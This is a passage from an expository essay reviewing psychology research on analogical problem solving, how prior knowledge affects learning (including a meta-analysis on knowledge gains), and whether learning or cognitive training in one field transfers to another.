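The failure was "not of storage but of access", as Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus put it. The hint did not specify which story to use or how to use it, so people who succeeded after it had matched the story to the problem and adapted the solution without help. But besides telling them that something they knew was relevant, the hint narrowed the search to three stories. They could try each in turn, which Gick and Holyoak concede would be impractical with everything a person remembers. People can give themselves a hint by following Pólya's advice to think of a similar problem, but they still have to search everything they remember.

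People may also have thought of the fortress story and dismissed it. Perfetto, Bransford and Franks (1983), in *Constraints on access in a problem solving context*, tested this with riddles, one of which asks how a man could lawfully marry twenty women in the same town without divorcing any of them. Participants had earlier read sentences that practically gave away the answers, such as one about a minister marrying several people each week. Those who were not told of the connection mostly failed to use the sentences, but not because they had recalled and rejected them. The riddles needed no mapping between distant fields, so the difficulty of analogy can't fully explain the failures with the fortress story.

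About a quarter of those who read the fortress story in Experiment V never solved the problem, even with the hint. They failed at a later step, and such failures are probably more common in harder subjects. Novick and Holyoak (1991) found that students often matched the parts of two mathematics problems but then failed to adapt the solution.

### When the new problem looks like the old one

People do much better when the two problems resemble each other on the surface. Holyoak and Koh turned the light bulb advertisement into a problem and gave it, without a hint, to 21 psychology students whose textbook explained the radiation problem and who had discussed it in class three to seven days earlier. Of these students, 81% thought of using several weak lasers, compared with 10% of students with other textbooks. Three of the four who failed could not solve the radiation problem either, so they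 had probably never learned the solution.

Days later, in a laboratory, these students used what they knew without anyone suggesting that it was relevant. A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is. The converging solution can therefore be inert for one problem and come readily to mind for another, so it makes little sense to call knowledge inert without saying which problems it is inert for.

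In a second experiment, Holyoak and Koh varied how similar the problems were in appearance and in underlying structure. Both kinds of similarity affected whether people used the earlier problem unprompted. Once people were told it was relevant, structure mattered more. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus found a similar split with stories. New stories mostly reminded people of old ones with similar characters and settings, but the same people judged stories with the same underlying plot to be better matches.

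### Comparing two stories

If people store the fortress story as a story about soldiers, a problem about a tumour is unlikely to remind them of it. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried to get people to store something more abstract. When people read only one story, asking them to summarise it, telling them the principle behind it or showing them a diagram did little to increase how many used it unprompted.

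Giving people two stories and asking how they were alike worked better. In the second story, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water on it at the same time. People who compared the stories were more likely to solve the radiation problem, both before and after a hint. Those who described the similarity as forces converging on a target did best, which suggests that they had formed a schema. Stating the principle also helped when people read two stories, although it had been nearly useless with one.

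Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, confirmed that comparing the stories mattered. Students in two of their groups read both stories. Without a hint, 47% of those who compared the stories solved the problem, but only 16% of those who summarised each one did. After a hint, the two groups did about equally well (68% and 74%), so comparing the stories mainly helped students notice that they were relevant.

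But this benefit was fragile. In 1986, Rachel Spencer and Robert Weisberg tested some students who got the stories from one person as an experiment, then the radiation problem from their instructor as a class demonstration. Hardly any used the stories without a hint, even when the gap was only a few minutes. Catrambone and Holyoak pointed out that most of these students had described the similarity poorly, so the study could show little about whether a good schema would have helped. But when they put an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the problem in their own study, only 11% of students who had compared the stories solved the problem unprompted after half an hour, and 7% after a week. Since the results were only slightly worse after a week, they suspected that the change of setting did more harm than the delay.

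They then reworded the problem so that it mentioned the rays reaching the tumour "all at once", a feature it shared with the stories. They replaced the open question about similarities with detailed ones about each story's goal, obstacle and method, including why the soldiers had to arrive together. They also added a third case, about an aquarium. A week later, after another unrelated task, 74% of 23 students solved the problem without a hint. It made no clear difference whether the students had solved the aquarium problem themselves or read it with its solution.

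This is the best evidence that teaching can make knowledge available in a new setting, but the sample was small and the teaching was very specific. The experimenters knew which problem the students would face, so they chose three cases with the same solution, asked about the features that mattered, and put a reminder of one of those features into the problem. The new wording alone had helped only a little, raising the figure after a week from 7% to 23%. The students had learned to recognise one type of problem, as a chess player learns a pattern, and there is no evidence that they became better at noticing analogies in general. The results therefore support the conditional reading, on which knowledge becomes valuable once someone adds a means of reuse, but do not test the general-method reading.

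Bauernschmidt tried an instruction less tied to the content, telling people in advance to remember the relevant features of a problem, much as someone might make a mental note to post a letter. They did better than people in her earlier experiment who weren't given such an instruction, and its form made no significant difference. However, the instruction still had to come before the problem, from someone who knew it would be useful.

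### Bringing back old examples

All these methods depend on what people do when they first learn something, so they don't help with what someone learned carelessly ten years ago. In *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) asked whether comparing two new cases could help people recall an old one.

The participants were 124 management consultants with about 15 years' experience on average, who were taking a negotiation course. They read two cases of contingent contracts, agreements whose terms depend on the outcome of a future event. Half compared the cases, and half studied them one at a time. All the consultants then tried to recall an example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience.

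Of the consultants who compared the cases, 70% recalled an example with at least some elements of a contingent contract, against 47% of the others. Nineteen consultants, 12 of them from the comparison group, recalled "value billing", in which a firm charges a low fee plus a bonus if its advice succeeds. Consultants know this arrangement well but don't call it a contingent contract. In a practice negotiation afterwards, 59% of pairs from the comparison group used a contingent contract, against 33% of the other pairs.

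Reading two cases was not enough to make people compare them. Only 17% of the consultants who studied the cases separately made any link between them, although the cases were on consecutive pages. In a later experiment, business students who read two cases separately recalled no better examples than students who read only one. Gentner (2025) adds that people are more likely to keep an abstract schema if they have a label for it. The consultants had the term "value billing" but no name for the wider category it belonged to.

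The consultants might have invented their examples to fit the principle. To rule this out, Gentner and colleagues gave 73 undergraduates seven negotiation stories to read and, half an hour later, two new cases. One of the earlier stories had the same kind of contract as the new cases, and two others only looked similar. The story with the matching contract was recalled by 27% of the students who compared the new cases and 6% of those who read the cases one at a time. The students who compared them were also less likely to recall a story that only looked similar (30% against 78%). Still, almost three quarters of the students who compared the cases didn't recall the story that would have helped.

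A computer model called MAC/FAC offers an explanation. It scores each memory by how much it shares with the current case, after scaling every description to the same total weight. In an invented example, each story has three relations, such as one thing preventing another, and six surface details, such as soldiers and roads, all counted equally. A new case scores 3/9, or 0.33, with a story that shares only its relations, and 6/9, or 0.67, with one that shares only its details, so the story that looks similar scores higher. Comparing two cases strips away the details and leaves a schema with the three relations. The schema scores 3/(√3 × √9), or 0.58, with the useful story and zero with the misleading one.

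This result bears on the view that the organisation of knowledge is the method of reuse. The consultants had stored their examples years earlier, so the comparison changed what they used to search their memory rather than how they had stored the examples. At least part of the means of reuse can therefore arrive long after the knowledge, which counts against the claim that a person must relearn something to use it in a new setting. However, someone still had to choose two cases that illustrated the right principle, and a person facing a problem alone doesn't usually have two such cases.

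Comparing two unsolved problems may be more practical. Kenneth Kurtz and Jeffrey Loewenstein found in 2007 that people who had read the fortress story solved the radiation problem about 50% of the time if they compared it with a second problem that had the same solution, and about 15% of the time otherwise. When Gentner and colleagues repeated this with five cases to read and a delay, the figures fell to 31% and 5%. It is less clear that the fortress story was responsible in the repeat study. The group that compared the problems also learned that one strategy would solve both, and the second problem, about a fire, was easier, so some of them may have solved it first and then applied the answer to the radiation problem. Only 18% of them said that the fortress story had come to mind, hardly more than the 14% in the other group.

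### Experts and scientists at work

Most people in these experiments were beginners at the type of problem they faced. In 1988, Laura Novick compared students with high and lower scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test. The high scorers were more likely to use an earlier problem that had the same structure but a different story. When an earlier problem looked similar but needed a different method, it misled both groups, though the high scorers abandoned the wrong method sooner. Novick and Holyoak later found that mathematical expertise predicted how well students transferred a solution, while general skill at analogies did not. This agrees with how the expert physicists sorted problems by principle, and it suggests that people get better at noticing analogies one field at a time.

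Critics object that laboratory experiments underestimate how readily people use relevant knowledge without being prompted. Participants read a story once, for no reason they care about, and then have to connect it with one particular problem. In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings at four molecular biology laboratories and counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings. Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar later asked people to think of analogies for a political argument about cutting Canada's budget deficit, and most came from subjects that had little to do with politics or money.

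The objection has some force, but these observations conflict with the experiments less than they seem to. Only two of the biologists' 99 analogies came from outside biology. Most compared closely related things, such as two organisms, and Holyoak and Koh's students also did well when the problems were alike. Blanchette and Dunbar asked people for analogies, which in effect gave them the hint to search their memories, and any suitable memory would do. In the radiation problem, people have to think of one particular story without knowing to look for one.

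An observer in a laboratory also hears only the analogies that scientists make and can't count the ones they miss, whereas an experimenter can, because every participant has read the same story. Scientists who know thousands of things that might be relevant could make many analogies in a meeting and still miss most of the ones available to them.

Meetings also improve the odds, because only one person has to notice a useful connection. If each of eight scientists independently had a 20% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The true gain would be smaller, because colleagues have read many of the same papers and so their chances aren't independent. But a group can reuse its knowledge quite reliably even if each member usually fails to, as long as whoever notices the connection mentions it.

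The consultants help test the objection because they were motivated professionals drawing on their own work experience. They spent about 45 minutes on the materials and were explicitly asked for an example, which is more help than people get with most problems. Even so, about half of those who had not compared the cases failed to recall any contingent contract, though many of them probably worked under one.

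## Does knowing more help people learn the next thing?

A consultant who has worked under several contingent contracts but cannot recall one when asked might still follow a lecture about them more easily than a beginner would, without thinking of any particular contract. If this kind of help is common, then the strict reading, that unused knowledge is worth nothing, is false.

The educational psychologist David Ausubel wrote the best-known statement of this idea in 1968: "The most important single factor influencing learning is what the learner already knows." He advised teachers to find out what that was and teach accordingly. Researchers now discuss a bolder claim, the knowledge-is-power hypothesis, which holds that knowledge of a field is among the strongest influences on how well people perform and learn in it. The abstract of a talk, Munich Center of the Learning Sciences' *Online Guest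 Talk by Prof. Michael Schneider* (2022), describes the hypothesis as "almost a dogma". If it is right, learners with low aptitude scores can make up for them by acquiring knowledge, as the young football experts seemed to do, but pupils who start ahead of their class should also get further ahead. Psychologists call this widening gap a Matthew effect. When the pupils who start behind catch up, they call it a compensation effect.

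### High scores and learning

The usual evidence for the hypothesis is that people who know more before a course also know more after it. *Prior knowledge in recalling arguments in bioethical dilemmas* repeats an estimate from the educational researcher Filip Dochy and colleagues that prior knowledge explains between 30% and 60% of the variation in learning outcomes. But these outcomes are final scores, which include what learners already knew.

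In an invented example of the problem, four learners each take a test marked out of 100, have one of four lessons, and take the test again.

| Learner | Before | After lesson A | After lesson B | After lesson C | After lesson D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Cara | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Dev | 50 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 65 |

Nobody learned anything from lesson A, and everyone gained 20 points from lesson B. Learners who already knew more gained more from lesson C (25 points for Dev, 10 for Ana) and less from lesson D (15 for Dev, 30 for Ana). Yet the correlation between the scores before and after is 1 for all four lessons, because the learners always finish in the same order and with evenly spaced scores. To find out whether knowledge helps people learn, researchers have to compare the first score with the knowledge gain, which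 is how much the score rises.

Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, made both comparisons in a meta-analysis of 8,776 results from 493 studies with 126,050 participants. The average correlation between knowledge before and after learning was high, at 0.53. The average correlation between prior knowledge and knowledge gain was −0.059, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

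Only 69 of the studies allowed the second calculation. Many researchers reported only one of the two correlations, though their data would have given both, and many treated the first as evidence about learning. Simonsmeier and colleagues include some of their own earlier work in that criticism.

Results varied widely around the average. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which 95% of future results should fall, runs from −0.688 to 0.621. This means the learners who knew most gained far more than their peers in some studies and far less in others. But only 6% of the correlations were beyond 0.50 in either direction, and about 37% lay between −0.10 and 0.10. The correlations had a single peak near zero, not the two clusters that should have appeared if correct knowledge always helped and mistaken knowledge always hindered. Simonsmeier and colleagues conclude that neither "knowledge is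 power" nor the claim that prior knowledge hardly matters is true as a general statement.

### How to measure a gain

The figure of −0.059 depends on a particular way of measuring gains. The obvious way is to subtract the first score from the second, but a learner who starts at 90 out of 100 can then gain at most 10 points. Normalised gain, a measure associated with the physicist Richard Hake, divides the points a learner gained by the points that were still available:

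normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

A learner who goes from 80 to 90 has a normalised gain of 10/20, or 0.5. A learner who goes from 0 to 50 has the same normalised gain, but critics object that the second learner acquired five times as much. The same problem arises in Lesson B, where everyone gained 20 points. Ana's normalised gain is 20/80 = 0.25 and Dev's is 20/50 = 0.40, so by this measure Dev learned more.

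Simonsmeier and colleagues therefore also measured gain by simple subtraction, and the average correlation fell to −0.263, partly because high scorers had little room to improve. On average, neither measure supports the hypothesis. The result for normalised gain is especially informative because critics of that measure think it favours people who already know a lot.

Chance is a more awkward problem, and it affects the measures of both prior knowledge and gain. Suppose a pupil knows enough to score 40 before a lesson and 60 after it, but guesses well on the first test and scores 50. The lucky guesses make the pupil look more knowledgeable and cut the apparent gain from 20 points to 10. Luck on the first test therefore makes prior knowledge look less helpful than it is. Simonsmeier and colleagues reply that the tests must have been fairly reliable, or the first and second scores would not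 have agreed so well.

But a correlation of 0.53 leaves plenty of room for the problem. They quote a formula for the correlation between the first score and the simple gain:

correlation with gain = (r·s₂ − s₁) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂)

Here r is the correlation between scores before and after the lesson, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of those scores (how spread out they are). If the spread stays the same and r is 0.53, the correlation between the first score and the gain has to be −0.48. It reaches zero only if the scores are almost 1.9 times as spread out after the lesson as before. We would therefore expect a negative correlation unless the scores become much more spread out, and some of it may come from luck and bad days. Prior knowledge may have helped more in these studies than the average suggests.

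Experiments that randomly assign who gets the knowledge are better evidence of cause. The meta-analysis found nine, which gave some learners between 5 and 180 minutes of extra teaching before a lesson that everybody took. The extra teaching had an average correlation of 0.39 with the final score. But none of the nine reported how much scores rose from before the lesson to after it, so the learners with extra teaching may have kept their head start without learning any more from the lesson.

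The kind of lesson also seemed to matter. When the teaching included written materials, learners who knew more gained more (a correlation of 0.219). Without written materials, the correlation was −0.194, which was not reliably different from zero. Learners who knew more also did relatively better when the work was demanding, which makes sense if demanding lessons leave people to fill in more for themselves. But Simonsmeier and colleagues know of no theory that predicts the result for written materials, and they found both patterns by testing many possible influences.

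### Why the same knowledge can help and hinder

The explanations they favor for the near-zero average are that knowledge helps and hinders learning at the same time, and that people need only a certain amount of it.

Knowledge helps people learn by directing their attention to what matters and making new information easier to interpret. It lets them group new items into chunks, as chess players do. People who know which strategies work well can explore a problem sensibly and build better strategies. People who know a subject can also judge whether a new claim about it is plausible.

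But people who have learned where to look can miss something better, as those trained on one water-jar recipe did. A procedure practised until it is automatic becomes hard to change. The more a person knows about a topic, the more related facts they have to confuse. Incomplete knowledge also leads people to wrong conclusions, as when children who see flat ground around them infer that the Earth is a disc. Even correct knowledge can mislead in a new subject. Children who are fluent with whole numbers have trouble with fractions, which look similar but behave differently. For instance, there is always another fraction between any two fractions, although no whole number lies between 3 and 4. *The prior knowledge paradox* (2025), an essay for teachers, reports that Michael Schneider and Bianca Simonsmeier reviewed 16 such mechanisms that same year.

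If the helpful and harmful effects roughly cancel out in most lessons, most correlations will be near zero and a few will be large. This explanation is plausible, but some mixture of effects could explain any result, so researchers can test it only by measuring each effect separately, for example by recording how much learners confuse old facts with new ones.

The second explanation is that prior knowledge matters only up to a threshold. Nobody can learn to add fractions without understanding whole numbers, but a pupil who does mental arithmetic slightly faster than the rest of the class may have no advantage. Schools usually teach fractions only to children who already know whole numbers, so a study of such a class would find no link between prior knowledge and gain, even though the pupils needed that knowledge. This explanation makes a clearer prediction than the first: the link should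 be stronger among the learners who know least. The meta-analysis could not test this.

A correlation near zero is also weak evidence about the value of stored knowledge, because knowledge could be essential to later learning up to some threshold and add very little after that. The correlation compares people who know a fair amount with people who know somewhat more, and doesn't include people who know nothing.

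### Brod's three conditions

In *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning*, a commentary on the meta-analysis, Brod (2021) argues that prior knowledge reliably helps only if the learner activates it (brings it to mind), it is relevant to what the learner is trying to learn, and it is congruent (agrees) with the new material.

In 1972, John Bransford and Marcia Johnson gave people a passage describing a familiar activity, washing clothes, without saying what the activity was. Some learned the topic before reading, some afterwards and some not at all. Those who knew it beforehand understood the passage much better and remembered more of it. All of them presumably knew how to wash clothes, but that knowledge helped only readers who could connect it with the sentences as they read. They needed to know the topic before reading, whereas a hint let people use the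 fortress story long after they had read it.

The second condition explains why people find it much harder to remember that a stranger's surname is Baker than that the stranger is a baker. They know the word in both cases, and may even know another Baker, but this gives them no reason to connect the name with this face. The occupation brings a good deal to mind, and people reported using those associations, for instance by picturing the face under a baker's hat. Irrelevant knowledge can even cause memory errors, as when football experts falsely remembered seeing the names of teams.

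New information can be more or less congruent with what a learner already knows. Someone with an ordinary idea of whales can easily add the fact that they live in the Arctic Ocean. Learning that killer whales belong to the dolphin family takes more adjustment, because the learner has to reconsider which features define the group. Learning that whales are mammals is harder still for anyone who thinks they are fish. In general, the more a learner has to rearrange existing knowledge, the harder the learning is, although people sometimes remember a fact well because it surprises them.

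Brod thinks these conditions make the results of the meta-analysis less surprising. The first tests probably measured relevant knowledge, but nobody recorded whether learners activated it during the lesson or how well it agreed with what they were learning. He adds that Ausubel said only that prior knowledge would strongly affect what a student learned, not that it would always help. On that interpretation, large negative and large positive correlations both support Ausubel's claim.

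This reasoning risks being circular, as did the claim that good organisation explains successful reuse, because if knowledge fails to help, someone can say afterwards that the learner did not activate it. But Brod's first condition is easier to test than most, because an experimenter can give a hint to only half the participants, as Bransford and Johnson did. Relevance is harder to judge in advance. Furst points out in *When Prior Knowledge Helps, and When It Doesn’t* that it depends on the goal. The belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia is wrong in a lesson on capitals, but good enough for working out which country a visitor to Sydney is in.

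Ausubel's method for meeting such conditions was the advance organiser, a short overview that gives learners the main ideas of a topic and how they fit together before the details. *The prior knowledge paradox* explains that the aim is to shape which knowledge a learner brings to the new material rather than leave it to chance. In a 2012 experiment, Johannes Gurlitt and colleagues improved such overviews by making students fill in missing letters in the key terms.

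Simonsmeier and colleagues hold that knowledge in long-term memory cannot affect learning until it is activated. If so, knowledge that makes a lesson easier is in use during the lesson, and defenders of the strict reading could say that it fits their rule that unused knowledge has no value. But readers who knew the topic of the washing passage understood its sentences without having to search for a solution and adapt it. Counting this as reuse makes the strict reading hard to refute but not very informative, because almost any knowledge of a language or a subject would then count as reused whenever its owner read something.

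### Learning facts that nobody could know

When people already know something about a lesson's topic, it is hard to separate what they learned from what they knew. In 2021, Amber Witherby and Shana Carpenter avoided this problem by teaching false facts, which none of their students could have known. The students first took a test of their knowledge of football and cooking. They then answered questions about the false facts on both subjects, saw the supposedly correct answers, and later took a final test on the same questions.

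Students who knew more about football learned more of the new football facts, and the same was true of cooking. Witherby and Carpenter called this a rich-get-richer effect. Knowledge of one subject did not predict learning in the other. This is the most useful part of the result, because a good memory or hard work should have helped students learn more about both.

However, Kaminske (2022) points out in *Prior Knowledge and Retrieval Practice* that nobody controlled how the students acquired their knowledge, and that whatever made some of them football experts may also have made them good at learning about football. Interest is the obvious candidate. In their third experiment, Witherby and Carpenter asked students how curious they were about each answer before showing it, and curiosity statistically accounted for the link between knowledge and learning. Knowing about football may make people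 curious about it, or people who are already curious may learn more about it. The Learning Scientists' *Prior Knowledge and Learning New Information* suggests that knowledge, interest and curiosity reinforce one another, which is probably right but makes it hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the knowledge itself.

An older experiment avoids much of this difficulty by controlling how many facts people had. *Learning of nondomain facts in high- and low-knowledge domains* (2001) found that people recalled new facts about a concept better if they already had five facts about it than if they had one. How often they had encountered the concept before made no difference, so familiarity alone does not explain the advantage. This is fairly direct evidence that knowing more about a concept can make the next fact about it easier to remember.

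Knowing more about a subject may make new facts about it easier to learn but slower to retrieve. The psychologist John R. Anderson had people learn facts about individuals and then taught them more about the same individuals. They learned the new facts faster than facts about strangers but took longer to retrieve them. The simple model of a stored item's value rests on the assumption that knowing more does not change the chance of finding the right item. These results suggest that knowing more can slow retrieval, though a slow answer is usually much better than none.

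Learning facts is also easier than combining them. Varga, Cronin-Golomb and Bauer (2022), in *Self-derivation of new knowledge through memory integration*, taught adults pairs of new facts from which they could work out a third. Some people first received general background on the subject, which helped them remember the individual facts but not combine them. They combined the facts better when the early material also included one of the two facts they needed. Combining facts is the step that most resembles reuse, and it depended on much more specific knowledge than general background.

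Whether prior knowledge helps also depends on the type of fact. In *Acquiring New Factual Information*, it improved people's memory for facts about how things look or feel, and the benefit lasted at least a week. It did not improve their memory for facts about what things do.

### Three days of training

Testing whether knowledge of a field causes people to learn more in that field requires giving the knowledge to people chosen at random. Zachary Buchin and Neil Mulligan did this in *Prior Knowledge and New Learning*, a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied*. They assigned participants to study either historical geology or sensation and perception for three days. Each participant studied three of their field's four topics.

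The participants then spent about two hours reading short texts on all eight topics and studying them further. For some topics they answered questions and checked their answers, and for others they reread the main ideas. Two days later they took a test. The relevant comparison is between the fourth topic in the field they had trained in and the topics in the other field. All of these were new to them, but they had three days of background for only the fourth topic.

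Hendrick (2025) reports in *How Much Does Prior Knowledge Really Matter for Learning?* that background knowledge did not help participants learn a new topic in their own field. They did no better on the final test, in how much they gained, or on the practice questions, although they felt that the topic took less mental effort. A lesson that feels easier because the subject is familiar may therefore not teach people any more.

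Buchin and Mulligan (2023), in *Retrieval-Based Learning and Prior Knowledge*, reported a "substantial benefit" from three days of training in the same two fields. Kaminske describes that experiment as comparing topics people had trained in with a topic they had not, and people scored higher on the trained topics in the final test. Practising recall helped equally whether people knew a lot or a little. Together the two papers suggest that knowledge helped people learn more material on the same topic, but not on a related one.

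Hendrick's main objection is that an expert's richly connected knowledge takes months or years to build, and the participants may have acquired only surface familiarity in three days. Furst similarly distinguishes shallow knowledge, which is new, sparse and unpractised, from deep knowledge, which learners have organised well and can recall from a short prompt. On this view, the football fans in Witherby and Carpenter's study had deep knowledge and the geology students did not.

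Studies of birdwatchers give the objection some support. In a study by Erik Wing and colleagues, quoted in Bownds (2022), expert birdwatchers grouped birds by what they knew about them, while novices grouped them by appearance. The experts confused similar birds less often, even when the species were new to them. In another experiment, presented at a Cognitive Neuroscience Society conference, experts and matched controls received the same two hours of training to tell unfamiliar species apart, and the experts improved more. Buchin and Mulligan looked for this kind of advantage on new material and did not find it. But the experts chose to become birdwatchers, and they may always have been more interested in birds or better at seeing small differences between them.

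In the 2023 experiment, three days of roughly 45-minute lessons came to about two and a quarter hours of study. Much of what pupils know about a school subject comes from short units like this, which they seldom revisit. If the objection is right that only deep knowledge helps people learn a neighbouring topic, teachers cannot justify such units by saying that they will make later topics in the subject easier to learn.

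Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation either, because much briefer learning has helped in other experiments. Five facts about a concept were better than one, and students who had struggled to invent a statistical method learned more from a later worked example. In each case the earlier learning was closely related to what came next. The topics in Buchin and Mulligan's fields were much further apart. In the 2023 study, the topics in sensation and perception were colour, hearing, the skin senses and the chemical senses. Someone who has studied colour vision and hearing knows little that explains how the tongue detects salt, even though a textbook puts them all in one chapter. The earlier knowledge was therefore mostly irrelevant by Brod's second condition.

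Other studies also suggest that a shared subject is a poor guide to whether prior knowledge will help with a new topic. *The effects of the topic-specific and topic-general prior knowledge on learning* (2025) tested 59 undergraduates and found that both the amount and the specificity of their prior knowledge influenced what they learned from two texts. Delahay and Lovett (2019), in *Prerequisite Knowledge Aids Learning of a Novel Topic in the Psychology Domain*, found that students who were better at graphs and experimental design did better on far-transfer tasks for a new topic in psychology. Those skills are useful in many sciences, and for some psychology lessons they may help more than further study of psychology. But this result is only a correlation, and it may partly reflect that good students tend to be good at graphs.

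Relevance and depth are hard to separate, because experts know more of the connections between topics. Someone who has studied perception for years knows principles that apply to all the senses, such as how people adapt to a constant stimulus, and so knows more that is relevant to taste than a beginner does. Researchers could separate the two by giving some people long training and others short training, then teaching everyone two new topics, one that uses a principle from the training and one that merely belongs to the same field. For the long training, they could use an oversubscribed university course that admits students by lottery, so they wouldn't have to persuade people to study a subject for a year.

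## Does learning in one field help in another?

If three days spent on hearing and colour vision don't make it easier to learn about taste, learning in one field should help in another even less often. Yet nineteenth-century teachers taught Latin and geometry partly because they thought these subjects strengthened general powers of reasoning, observation and attention, which pupils could then use on anything. This doctrine, called formal discipline, is an early form of the general-method reading, which holds that knowledge needs a teachable method of reuse that works across fields.

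### Shared elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested the doctrine on very small tasks. Five people practised marking every word with both *e* and *s* on printed pages. Before and after the practice, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words and capital As. If the practice had trained a general power of observation, they should have improved about as much on these other tasks. They improved less, and more in speed than in accuracy. Accuracy improved most clearly with *s* and *p* and with *e* and *r*, pairs that each share a letter with the practised one.

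In another experiment, one person practised marking verbs for 90 minutes and cut the time for ten pages from 417 seconds to 341. The time for marking other parts of speech fell only from 412 seconds to 398, though the person made fewer mistakes in both tasks. People who had learned to estimate the areas of rectangles also improved less with other shapes than with rectangles.

Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough and warned readers not to take individual scores too seriously. They also tested only how well people did on the second task, though they acknowledged that practice might help someone improve faster at a new task even if it didn't make them better at it at first. Bransford and Schwartz took up that possibility a century later.

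Edward Thorndike theorized from the results that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share elements. Learning to add helps a child multiply because multiplication involves addition. The elements can be procedures as well as facts, so French may help with German because both involve looking up words in a dictionary. In the 1920s Thorndike tested thousands of school pupils at the beginning and end of a year to see whether those who took Latin or mathematics gained more in general thinking than those who took cookery or drama. The differences were small. He concluded that Latin had seemed to produce good thinkers because the pupils who took it were already good thinkers.

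The National Academies point out that the theory is circular if a researcher first observes transfer and then infers which elements the two tasks must have shared. The psychologists Mark Singley and John Anderson avoided this in 1989 by analysing the tasks beforehand. They taught people several computer text editors in turn, and described the skill of using each one as a set of IF–THEN rules. The number of rules that two editors shared predicted how much time people saved in learning the second. People transferred what they had learned even between editors that looked quite different on screen but shared many rules.

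### Judd's underwater target

Charles Judd thought Thorndike had underestimated general principles. In an experiment he reported in 1908, boys of about eleven threw small darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target is not where it appears to be. Judd and a colleague taught one group the theory of refraction and left the other to learn by practice. With the target under twelve inches of water, the two groups did about equally well, because all the boys first had to learn to throw a dart. When the depth changed to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

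Judd did not report how many boys took part or what they scored. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment with 90 older boys, using air guns because they had found that darts bounced off the water. They counted how many shots each boy needed to master each depth.

| Group (30 boys in each) | Shots needed at six inches | Shots needed at two inches |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.1 | 6.0 |
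| Explanation of refraction | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Explanation, plus a sentence about depth | 7.7 | 4.6 |

These differences support Judd but are much smaller than his account suggests. Theory helped a little at both depths, and more when the explanation included one extra sentence on how a deeper object appears further from its true position. Even the boys who were given no explanation improved by about a third from one depth to the next.

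Judd's result fits Thorndike's theory better than either man seemed to think, because a principle can be one of the elements that two tasks share. Their disagreement was really about how broad the shared elements can be. Learning a principle of optics helped boys hit underwater targets when the depth changed, but nobody asked whether it helped them with any other task.

In 1993 the psychologist Douglas Detterman made a more sweeping case against transfer in *Transfer on Trial*, a book he edited with Robert Sternberg. He argued that most experiments fail to find transfer, and that in many of those reported as successes, the researchers told people, more or less openly, to use what they had just learned. In his view, someone who solves the radiation problem after a hint is following an instruction. He advised teaching people exactly what you want them to know instead of teaching them something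 else and hoping they will work it out. Other contributors to the book, including Earl Butterfield and James Greeno, argued that transfer does occur.

His objection to hints is fair if transfer means unprompted use, but people who succeed only after a hint have still gained something from the earlier learning.

### Training the mind in general

Many people hope to avoid the problem of transfer between fields by improving abilities that every field uses, usually through chess, music or exercises for working memory (the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time). Musicians and chess players score above average on tests of general ability, but showing whether the training is the cause requires experiments.

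Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined experiments that trained children and young adolescents in chess, music or working memory and then tested their intelligence, memory, literacy or mathematics. At first sight the results were promising, with trained children outscoring untrained children by an average of 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training. An effect of 0.12 would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

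However, the effects depended on what the untrained children did. In some experiments they did nothing special. In others they were an active control group, which did another engaging activity so that researchers would not mistake the excitement of something new for an effect of the training.

| Training and what it was meant to improve | Compared with children who did nothing special | Compared with an active control group |
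|---|---|---|
| Music, on other abilities and school subjects | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, on other abilities and school subjects | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The far-transfer effects in the first two rows almost disappear, while the near-transfer effect in the third row hardly changes. Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10.

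Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, then combined 14 meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 people, adding video games and exercise games to the kinds of training considered. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before any corrections. It fell to 0.00 when they counted only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. After these corrections, the averages for different kinds of training and trainee ranged from −0.03 to 0.02, no more variation than chance would produce.

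This last point matters because defenders of training often say that some programmes work and others don't. Gobet and Sala use an example from a textbook by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter to show how misleading such variety can be. The textbook presents 30 simulated studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, all generated by a computer from one true correlation of 0.33. Because the samples were small, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and the link seemed stronger in large organisations. A reader who didn't know the studies were simulated could easily invent a theory to explain why.

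In 2019, a group of 48 training researchers led by C. Shawn Green argued that because kinds of training differ, each should have its own pattern of effects. An average across all of them would then be uninformative. Gobet and Sala reply that this is a hypothesis, and that the lack of real variation between programmes counts against it. Their argument is good for the existing programmes, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit. For music, the 95% confidence interval against active controls runs from −0.07 to 0.12, and Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann later reanalysed the music studies and found a small positive effect.

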